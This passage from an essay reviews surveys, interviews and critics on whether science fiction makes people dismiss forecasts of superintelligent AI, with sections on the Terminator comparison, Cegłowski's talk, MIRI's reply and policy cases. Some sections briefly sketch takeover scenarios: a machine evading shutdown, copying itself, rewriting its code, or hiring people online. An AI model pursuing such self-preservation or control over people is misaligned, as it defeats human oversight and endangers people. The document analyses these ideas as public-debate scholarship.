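The survey also had no control group, such as people who had watched a different film. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species rose too, although the film is about neither. The film may have left people uneasy about the environment in general, or people may give higher ratings when they answer the same questions again two hours later. The fall in expected likelihood is harder to explain as an effect of being surveyed, because people trying to please researchers who were asking about climate change would more likely have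 raised their estimates.

(The ratings also give little support to the "finite pool of worry" that Agar and Vilaça assume. Concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty didn't measurably fall to make room for the climate, at least not that evening.)

A month later, 11 of the filmgoers came to group discussions, and most said the events in the film would never happen. One asked how anybody could freeze the world in a day. Another thought the film might make people see the problem as "a million miles away". A third complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and a fourth would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC. Several also said their worry had faded once they got back to daily life. These people discounted the forecast partly for its speed and partly for its source, but a sample of 11 volunteers can't show how common that is.

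The Norwich result is the best evidence that a film can make a real risk seem less likely, but it is weak evidence. It does show that people can worry more about a risk while thinking it less likely. So a survey that finds people are afraid of AI doesn't show that they expect the Singularity.

### The American audience

Leiserowitz's article *The Day After Tomorrow*, which shares the film's title, reports a different result in the United States. He ran national surveys one week before the film's release, three weeks after it and four months later. Among people who had seen the film, 83 percent said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age. Leiserowitz says viewers remained more convinced and more worried than non-viewers after he allowed for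 demographic and political differences.

He concludes that a film can change minds "at scale", but about a tenth of Americans saw this one in cinemas. Even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point.

Lowe and colleagues followed the same people through one evening, while Leiserowitz compared people who had gone to see the film with people who hadn't. Those who were already worried may have been keener to go, and controlling for age or political party doesn't fully remove that difference. It might be small, though, since hardly anyone in Norwich said they went because of the subject.

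The questions differed too. A viewer might learn from the film that the Gulf Stream could stop, but find the pace of events so absurd that they expect little to happen in their own lifetime. That person would count as more convinced in the American survey and less convinced in the British one. Timing may also matter. If people gradually forget that an idea came from fiction, as Appel and Richter propose, they should discount it most as they leave the cinema, which is when the Norwich researchers questioned them. Some people in Norwich also found the destruction of American landmarks remote. Any of these could explain the disagreement. To separate them, researchers would need to assign viewers to films at random and question them that night and again weeks later, which nobody has done.

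### The "killer robots" experiment

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to scare the public. In Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, describe an experiment they ran to test whether such a tactic works.

Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample got this list before the questions on autonomous weapons, as a reminder of science fiction, and the other half got it afterwards. The researchers also compared answers to questions that did and didn't call the weapons "killer robots".

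Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect overall. With about 500 people in each half, the experiment had a good chance of detecting even a small average effect of the reminder (*d* = 0.2). An earlier survey by Carpenter likewise found no difference in support for the campaign when the question said "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons".

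People who had seen a lot of science fiction were the exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if they had just gone through the list of films. Who saw the list first was random, so the reminder probably did strengthen the fans' opposition, although a result that appears only in a small subgroup is more likely than most to be a fluke. The general link between watching science fiction and opposing these weapons is weaker evidence of the films' influence, because the films may have made fans wary of armed machines, or wary people may like that kind of film.

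This study is the closest so far to a test of how thinking about science fiction affects people's later judgments about AI. However, it measured opposition to autonomous weapons, not belief in a forecast. If the reminder of science fiction had made the weapons seem like fantasy, people might have cared less about banning them. Overall, participants showed no sign of this, and the fans cared more about a ban.

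### Do people who watch more science fiction think differently about AI?

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They first asked people what came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 11 percent mentioned science fiction, and 35 people, fewer than 2 percent, named *The Terminator* or its computer, Skynet. Far more people said "robots." Science fiction came up far less often than in the conversations Yudkowsky described. He was talking about machines that surpass people, which may bring films to mind more readily than the term "artificial intelligence" does. But his listeners weren't a random sample, and this survey suggests that people associate AI with science fiction less automatically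 than he feared.

The amount of science fiction people watched predicted neither their support for AI in March nor how that support changed by the autumn. But people who followed technology news almost every day became more favourable by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, compared with people who rarely did.

Watching science fiction was linked to changes in support for AI only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, those who watched more science fiction became more supportive. Among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, those who watched more became less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news stories, which were mostly positive, help people recall the friendlier machines in fiction. But these combinations together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in people's later attitudes. Surveying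 the same people twice shows that the habit came before the change, which a single survey can't show, but something else could still have caused both.

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 what AI can do. About 19 percent ticked "take over the world", and 51 percent ticked "replace human jobs". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more or less likely than others to tick "take over the world".

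Nader and colleagues report that people who found AI in entertainment realistic were more likely to believe in a takeover, but the link looks weak in their own counts. Of those who found the portrayals realistic, 24 percent thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19 percent of those who found them unrealistic. If there were no link, a gap that large would still appear by chance nearly one time in five. The published test gives a much stronger result, possibly because it also included people with no view on realism. Even a reliable link wouldn't show which belief leads to the other, since people who already expect a takeover will naturally find films about one more realistic.

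A participant in one of their focus groups distinguished the prediction of an AI catastrophe from the plots of films, a distinction missing from the science-fiction objection. This person thought a catastrophe was realistic but expected it to look nothing like the films. They expected a machine that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimize some product.

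Support for a technology is a poor measure of belief that it will arrive. Brewer and Cuddy asked about both in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* In February 2024, they surveyed 1,015 American adults about copying human minds into computers and making other planets habitable. Nearly everyone who knows of these ideas knows them from fiction. If fiction makes ideas seem unreal, people who watch a lot of it should have found these two less likely than other people did.

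People who watched more science fiction thought it slightly more likely that humans would learn to transform other planets, but how much they watched had no clear link to how likely they thought mind uploading was. People who felt more immersed in what they watched rated both technologies as more likely. The links were small, at most about 0.16 points on a four-point scale for each step up in immersion. Following science news had a stronger link, at 0.29 points for each technology. Immersion could make a future seem more likely, but people who already think a future is possible may also find it easier to become immersed in a story about it.

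None of these surveys found that heavy viewers of science fiction were more dismissive, but films could still cause dismissal. People who never watch the genre still know its images, and they may be the ones who dismiss the forecast because of them. One member of a discussion group in *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of AI in medicine, had first come across AI in films "like Arnold Schwarzenegger" and took from them that it was "a fantasy world". A survey that compares heavy viewers with light ones could miss this kind of influence.

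### "In a hundred years"

Interviews are better at revealing this kind of reasoning. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

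Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction unprompted. About a third used a film as shorthand for a whole scenario. One student's entire answer about a bad future, for example, was "Like the Matrix!" One participant felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it. Participants found good futures much harder to describe, and most of those they described resembled the present with better household gadgets.

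Hardly any students rejected the films outright. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the rest thought it contained some truth and exaggerated it. But they typically put the very bad futures 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI.

The students' answers resemble the Norwich result, where people became more worried about climate change but thought it less likely to arrive in their own lifetimes. In both cases people seem to accept that the story has some truth in it but expect the events to happen later. This would be easy to miss in a poll that asks only whether something could ever happen. People who expect the Singularity much later are still rejecting Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts, because both gave dates within a few decades.

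Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns resemble science-fiction plots. They present this as an implication of the interviews and did not measure it. They had no comparison group of students who had grown up without the films, and a student might put superhuman machines 150 years away for reasons unrelated to films like *The Matrix*.

### What happens when newcomers hear the argument

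If people dismiss the forecast because they know only the film version, hearing the actual argument should change some minds. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at an 11 March 2026 Harvard talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions at the end.

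About 180 people came, and 89 answered an anonymous survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that its developers went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The people who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

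| Had heard about the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The pattern fits the idea that an argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. It also fits the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which well-informed sceptics hardly changed their views in eight weeks. The fall among the experts comes from only two people.

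But these newcomers weren't dismissive to begin with. They had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates beforehand were about as high as everyone else's. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 would raise an estimate of 50 percent by 12 points, but it would raise an estimate of 1 percent only to 1.6 percent. The survey would have missed that smaller change because respondents chose from ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%".

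Another reason for caution is that Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the survey. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and those who left unimpressed may be among them. The survey had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. People can also find an argument persuasive when it is wrong, as Alexander found with Velikovsky.

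### Is dismissal still widespread?

The science-fiction objection is supposed to help explain why so many people dismiss the Singularity. It isn't obvious that most people do.

Poll results vary with the part of the forecast they cover. For the first of Nielsen's steps, Nader and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Dafoe and Zhang on American opinion. The public gave a 54 percent chance that within ten years machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical human. This was well before ChatGPT, and a bolder forecast than many AI researchers would have made at the time. Brewer and Cuddy's respondents even leaned slightly towards expecting people to develop mind uploading.

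Kestin and Soares collect several earlier survey results on AI catastrophe. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. At the Harvard talk, 93 percent already agreed when they arrived, so that audience was unusual. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or a similar disaster. At least half of them therefore put the risk at 1 in 20 or higher, too high for an idea they considered fantasy.

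The 70 percent did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. A voter can think a disaster only 1 percent likely and still want governments to work on preventing it, and people tend to agree with worthy-sounding statements in polls. Similarly, 19 percent ticked "take over the world" in 2020, but the other 81 percent had not necessarily considered a takeover and ruled it out.

None of these polls asked about all three of Nielsen's steps together. People may well accept the first step and reject the rest, as Thorstad more or less does. The figures for the general public come from 2024 or earlier. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and Kestin and Soares think it plausible that everyone's view of the risk has shifted, so the 70 percent figure may not reflect opinion in December 2026.

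The polls show that the public does not automatically laugh off scenarios resembling *The Terminator*. If dismissal is common, it probably takes a milder form, such as the Budapest students' tendency to assume that such a future is a century or two away. Even that may be changing. The students Vicsek and Pinter interviewed after ChatGPT came out relied less on films and more on what they had seen AI do. To some, the films now looked exaggerated, while others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk that well.

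## The objection in public debate

Polls rarely ask people why they reject the Singularity, but critics who publish their views usually give reasons. Readers can check how much a critic's case depends on the comparison with fiction by crossing out every mention of films, novels and fairy tales and seeing what argument is left. The critics below are prominent, not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how common any kind of argument is.

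### The "Terminator centre"

In 2012, academics at Cambridge announced a project to study threats to human survival, including those from future technology. One newspaper reported that a "Terminator centre" would open, and another that Cambridge "boffins" feared the rise of the machines. Sandberg collected the headlines for the Oxford blog Practical Ethics and complained that they always came with pictures of red-eyed robot heads.

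Apart from the reference to the film, these headlines contain no argument against the project, and not all of them dismiss it. According to one, readers were more likely to die from robots than from cancer, which makes the danger sound larger than any researcher had shown it to be.

Sandberg thinks such images sustain themselves. Editors like a sharp contrast, such as staid old Cambridge studying a robot apocalypse. They illustrate the story with the best-known image of automation gone wrong, even when the researchers have explained that the real threat is very different. Other outlets copy the story and distort it a little more. Readers, including other journalists, get their idea of the subject from this coverage, and that idea shapes later stories.

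He didn't measure any of this, and few of the Americans whom Brewer and colleagues surveyed in 2020 connected AI with science fiction. But journalists seem to mention the films unprompted. In Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*, Carpenter writes that the press was already comparing autonomous weapons to *The Terminator* in 2007, six years before the campaign against "killer robots" began.

### Sofge and Dvorsky

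Erik Sofge, who called the Singularity a science-fiction writer's theory in his 2014 Popular Science article, draws on fiction more than most critics do. He points out that novelists and screenwriters tend to skip over how a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), a forgotten security program slowly becomes self-aware, and Vinge explains this in a few paragraphs at the end. In *The Terminator*, Skynet simply "got smart". Sofge thinks believers in the Singularity skip the same step by assuming that computers will become intelligent if they keep getting faster.

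Sofge uses fiction to explain this complaint, but the complaint is fair without it. A forecaster who can't say how anyone would build the first machine has left a gap in the forecast. Good's argument has this gap because it starts with an ultraintelligent machine already built.

Sofge's other arguments don't depend on stories. One is that earlier predictions failed. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1970 that human-level AI was three to eight years away. Sofge also argues that building superhuman machines requires understanding the human brain, which nobody does. He quotes the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who said that researchers were only building better and better specialized systems.

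The missed dates are still a reason to distrust new ones. The other two points are less convincing now, because engineers built the AI systems of 2026 without first working out how the brain thinks, and a single system can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

The futurist George Dvorsky objected to the article for two reasons, the "predictive power" of speculative fiction and the real possibility that people will lose control of their technology. The first is a poor defence, because nobody has shown that ideas from fiction come true unusually often. Dvorsky then invited Naam to a debate, which they published as *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

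Although Naam's novels feature linked minds and uploaded brains, he was the sceptic. He was sure that people could in principle build machines more intelligent than themselves, but he doubted that such machines would then improve explosively, because on many hard computing problems exponentially more computing power brings only roughly linear progress. He added that corporations are already superhuman in some ways and haven't improved explosively.

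Neither argument depends on fiction. The reply to the first is that those problems are hard to solve exactly in the worst cases, and engineers usually settle for a good approximate answer. The reply to the argument about corporations is that they can't copy their best employees overnight, while a machine could copy itself. Dvorsky replied instead that nobody expects intelligence to reach infinity, and that many specialized systems acting faster than people can follow could do great harm without any general intelligence. That may be true, but it is a different forecast from Vinge's.

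In the end they agreed to drop the word "Singularity". Naam disliked it because in mathematics it describes a value that goes to infinity, and because it had taken on religious overtones. Dvorsky thought its associations had made it fashionable to deny the forecast.

### Dennett's urban legend

The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the Singularity to an urban legend in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He wrote that it combines "a certain scientific plausibility" with a punch line that makes people shudder, like the claim that anyone who sneezes, belches and farts at the same moment will die.

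The forecast's plausibility and frightening content are weak evidence against it, because they help true warnings spread, such as one about a gas leak, as well as false stories.

Dennett's main argument, which doesn't depend on the comparison, was that alarm about the Singularity distracted people from the nearer danger of handing control to machines that can't think. Each step would make sense by itself. Once a program diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, for example, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. But people tend to overestimate how much machines understand, and to lose skills they no longer use. He thought society already depended so heavily on the internet that a crash could destroy society within days.

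This argument is about priorities, and it could be right even if the Singularity is coming. It assumes, as Agar and Vilaça do, that people can worry about only so much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, answered a similar complaint in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It guessed that attention to one danger from AI would instead draw attention to related ones. Neither side gave data, though the Norwich cinema survey slightly favours MIRI's guess.

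The two dangers also become more alike as machines improve. Dennett feared that people would give authority to machines that were "basically clueless". If people keep handing over control while the machines become more capable than humans, the result will be the situation he called a legend.

### Cegłowski's talk

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk called *Superintelligence* (2016) at a conference in Zagreb. He called the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope", but he didn't reject the idea on those grounds. He said he had to take the people who believed it seriously because there were so many of them.

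He began with an earlier fear that sounded just as wild. Before the first atomic test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, by fusing nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and releasing energy:

N14 + N14 ⇒ Mg24 + α + 17.7 MeV

The physicists had to find out whether this reaction would keep itself going. They concluded from their analysis that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but Cegłowski thinks nobody understands minds that well.

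He then set out the case for an intelligence explosion in six premises: thinking minds exist; brains are ordinary matter; much more intelligent minds are possible; computers can still become far faster; an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed; and it would want to improve itself. He attacked this case from the "inside", by asking whether it is true, and from the "outside", by asking what sort of people believe it and what the belief does to them. In its reply, MIRI counted 11 arguments of each kind. The table gives five of the inside arguments.

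| Cegłowski | MIRI |
|---|---|
| Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into a carrier, so intelligence doesn't give control over others | People are easier to persuade than cats, and anyone with an internet connection can hire them |
| Nobody can become a great surgeon by operating on the part of their own brain that does surgery | A program can rewrite its own code, restart and work better |
| Children need years among other people before they become intelligent | Software can learn from far more cases in the same time |
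| His brilliant roommate just played video games, so a brilliant machine may have no ambition | Engineers find it easier to specify a goal to maximize than a limited one, and companies have little reason to build idle machines |
| A genius stranded on an island achieves little, because intelligence belongs to whole civilizations | One machine could run many copies that share everything they learn |

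None of these objections involves a resemblance to science fiction, and some are better than others. The roommate is a weak example because one ambitious machine could be enough, even if many others were idle. Cegłowski also argues that programmers can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving a self-improving machine the right values. If so, such a machine would be more dangerous but no less likely, which supports the people he is criticizing. MIRI answers that researchers should look for designs that don't have to be perfect the first time.

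MIRI's reply about childhood includes a calculation. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year for 20 years, sees 100,000 patients. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people in 3.6 hours, so a program trained on one year of its records would get the equivalent of almost 50,000 years of practice. But software may not learn as much from a record as a doctor learns from a patient.

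Cegłowski's best objection in 2016 was based on how AI actually worked. Progress was coming from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and these networks had no part that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself more intelligent. This described the field well at the time. But AI systems now do some of the research that goes into their successors, so repeated self-improvement no longer requires such a part.

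The outside arguments are about the people who believe in superintelligence. Cegłowski calls their belief a religion for atheists, who imagine building a god instead of worshipping one. He describes an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in robes who argue irrefutably that a UFO will land in two years, and says a sensible person would notice the robes and stay at home. He cites Alexander's essay on distrusting clever arguments, and admits that he is very easily persuaded.

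MIRI replies that a good criticism has to work better against false claims than against true ones. Suppose one clown says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another says that 2 + 2 = 5. Showing that the claim implies 0 = 1 works only against the second. Calling the speaker a clown works equally well against both, so in terms of Bayes' rule the insult has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

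MIRI accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence that a person is wrong, but thinks listeners can mostly ignore it once they have heard the arguments. That is right for listeners who can judge the arguments, though Cegłowski's point was that he often can't. Someone in his position still has reason to be suspicious of a person who looks like a crank, but not to be certain that the person is wrong.

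The talk still circulates, and its judgement of the believers gets much of the attention. Boing Boing recommended it in June in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), an article that mentions Hawking's cat but has a headline about religion.

### Newport's fairy tale

In September 2026, several employees of Anthropic said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The next day, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He called the idea of self-improving machines a "trope" that futurists had been promoting since the 1960s, and a way to discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without engaging with technical details.

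Apart from these comparisons, Newport claims that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that it may not be possible, and that enlarging today's language models "won't be nearly enough". These claims, if right, are good reasons to doubt that such a machine will arrive soon. But the essay gives no evidence for them, so Newport relies heavily on the words "fairy tale" and "trope" to persuade readers. The idea's age doesn't support the argument either, because a forecast from the 1960s can be true.

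A safety researcher gave a good reply in a comment on an earlier post by Newport, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* The researcher agreed that language models won't lead to superintelligence and that it wasn't coming within five years, but "strenuously" disagreed that people should therefore stop talking about it. Another commenter's point supports this view. If language models can't get there, researchers will look for something that can. The limits of one method are better evidence about when superintelligence might arrive than about whether it will.

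Newport also blames a reckless OpenAI experiment for hacking attacks on the company Hugging Face that summer. He thinks the AI laboratories take such risks because they are convinced that humanity's fate depends on winning a race. He calls Anthropic's employees "far too weird" to act reasonably and wants outsiders to intervene.

In public debate, the believers' character is relevant to whether the public should trust them with dangerous experiments, though it doesn't show whether superintelligence is possible. Some of Cegłowski's outside arguments also work better as reasons for distrust than as evidence against superintelligence. A believer who tries to gain power because a machine might otherwise gain it is a problem even if no such machine is ever built.

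### Does fiction mislead the believers?

Science fiction might lead people to believe in the Singularity as well as to dismiss it. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba argues that science fiction encourages AI researchers to speculate. Writers such as Asimov, Clarke and William Gibson have inspired several generations of engineers, and some university courses use science fiction to teach AI. Grba thinks this can "sweeten" certain ideas, so that researchers prefer them whether or not they are sound.

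This is plausible, and it would make the researchers' support for the forecast weaker evidence. But Grba doesn't compare researchers who read science fiction with those who don't. He also treats a taste for science fiction as a possible sign of immaturity, which has no bearing on the forecast. His better objections don't depend on fiction. For example, he says that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but doesn't explain how anyone would create one.

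One believer's account suggests that science fiction can make the Singularity both more appealing and easier to dismiss. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Michael Wulfsohn (2018) describes becoming preoccupied with the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine. He liked science fiction, which made the scenario appealing and easy to imagine. But he kept thinking "nahhh, surely this can't be right!" as his mind tried to treat the idea as fiction. Each time, he was surprised that he couldn't rule out any of its main parts. He also hesitated to mention it to people who might think less of his judgement.

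Even at the height of this preoccupation, Wulfsohn would have given the scenario a probability well below 50 percent. But it dominated his attention. Slower or safer futures felt less real to him, and he didn't think about them much. So fiction may influence which futures a researcher studies without making them misjudge any probability when asked. The preoccupation faded after he began research that made him think about other scenarios in detail.

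Wulfsohn lists other influences, including a very well-written blog post, the concern of famous people, and the high value he places on intelligence. He can't know what he would have believed without the novels, and he is only one person.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 about AI's future and risks. In *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (2023), Shermohammed and Gates report that 75 percent said at some point in the interview that people would eventually build human-level AI or something like it. Another 22 percent thought this would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it.

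The researchers were divided over whether it would be hard to make such machines do what people want. The most common reason for thinking it would not be hard was that the problem would be solved in the normal course of development. Others said that humans have conflicting goals too, or that testing would catch dangerous behaviour. Resemblance to science fiction was not among the leading reasons.

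Gates explained the arguments during the interviews, so the answers show how researchers respond after hearing them, not how many would have dismissed a headline about the risks of AI. People who agree to a long conversation about these risks are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, and some may have been too polite to say that it sounded like science fiction. About half of the interviewees later said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, which suggests that many had not thought much about the arguments before.

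### Films and officials

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to his advisers a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

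The film prompted Reagan to put a question to somebody who could find the answer. Its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned about this weakness in the 1960s, so the story wasn't pure invention. Through the film, Reagan heard an expert's warning that he might never have read in Ware's papers.

It is less clear whether fiction influenced Joe Biden's AI policy. He watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI threatens the world, in the months before he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. But the order might have been the same without it. Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May, and the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from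 such companies in July. He had also seen fake images of himself.

Neither case shows how often films influence policy. The Reagans watched hundreds of films during his presidency, and historians write about the one that led to a directive. Nobody keeps a list of the films that had no effect on policy, or of the warnings that officials ignored because they sounded like a film. Reynolds (2023) mentions research suggesting that popular culture shaped how policymakers thought about security during the Cold War, but that influence is hard to separate from the effect of other things they knew.

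Officials can also use fiction to play down a danger. In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick quotes a US congressman who favoured light regulation and said that the possible harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". The remark offers no other argument against a takeover. Butterick replies that a machine at war with people would have no reason to build humanoid soldiers when other methods need fewer resources. Ruling out a robot army therefore does not rule out an attack by those other methods.

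The clearest sign that the science-fiction objection has affected policy comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended key events for her research, which *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) describes. In *The Skynet Factor*, she reports that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other specialists, asked disarmament organisations for help. The organisations turned it away because they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up hysteria. They launched their own campaign only in 2013, six years after scientists had begun to raise the alarm.

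On this account, the organisations feared that other people would think the weapons were imaginary, though they didn't think so themselves. The objection can therefore delay action even when none of the people deciding believe it. Still, campaigners may have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of money or staff, and they may now remember their reasons for refusing as simpler than they were.

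### Avoiding the films or using them

People who want others to take the Singularity or its dangers seriously disagree about how to handle the resemblance to science fiction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he wanted to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He thought talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made people take claims about AI less seriously, even if those things were possible, and brought in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He preferred the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence" partly for this reason.

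Sandberg had considered several ways to do this and saw problems with most of them. A title such as "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" would keep robots out of the newspaper coverage, but it would bore the people who fund research. Speaking only to important people doesn't help, because they dismiss silly-sounding ideas as readily as anyone and have more status to lose. Researchers who play down everything radical may end up trying to silence colleagues who mention it. He preferred to start with claims that sound sensible and gradually lead people to the more radical ones, though he admitted that this could take a lifetime.

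The journalist Matthew Yglesias argues in *The case for Terminator analogies* (April 2022) that people who worry about AI should accept the comparison with *The Terminator*, as skluug had argued before him. He noticed that they hate it, but he points out that most people have seen the film and will never read a book by Bostrom. A student who wanted to work on AI safety had complained to him that hardly any of his peers had heard of the subject.

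Yglesias wants to use Skynet as an example but leave out the androids. Skynet's operators try to switch it off too late, and he thinks this raises the right question, which is how to design such a machine safely before anyone builds it. The films also show why stopping the research is hard. The heroine tries to destroy the project that will create Skynet, but competing armies won't give up a weapon just because one laboratory has burned down.

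One of his arguments is weak. He points out that AI researchers who see no danger complain about the *Terminator* films, and concludes that worried researchers should embrace them. But those researchers could just as well be complaining because the films spread mistakes. A listener may also remember the android and forget the distinction, as most viewers apparently have.

The evidence doesn't favour either approach by much. In Young and Carpenter's experiment, neither a reminder of science fiction nor the phrase "killer robots" had a clear overall effect. Carpenter does think the phrase affected how the media covered the campaign. So a film reference may attract reporters without changing many minds. That could be useful to a campaign that nobody has heard of, but less useful to one that already gets plenty of coverage. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats from technology,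 did get coverage, but one of its members told Hilden, in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, that in its early days every article about its work on AI risk featured the Terminator.

Young and Carpenter's experiment measured attitudes to weapons, so it also can't show whether either approach makes a forecast more believable. Yglesias himself was unsure how much it mattered whether the public understood the subject.
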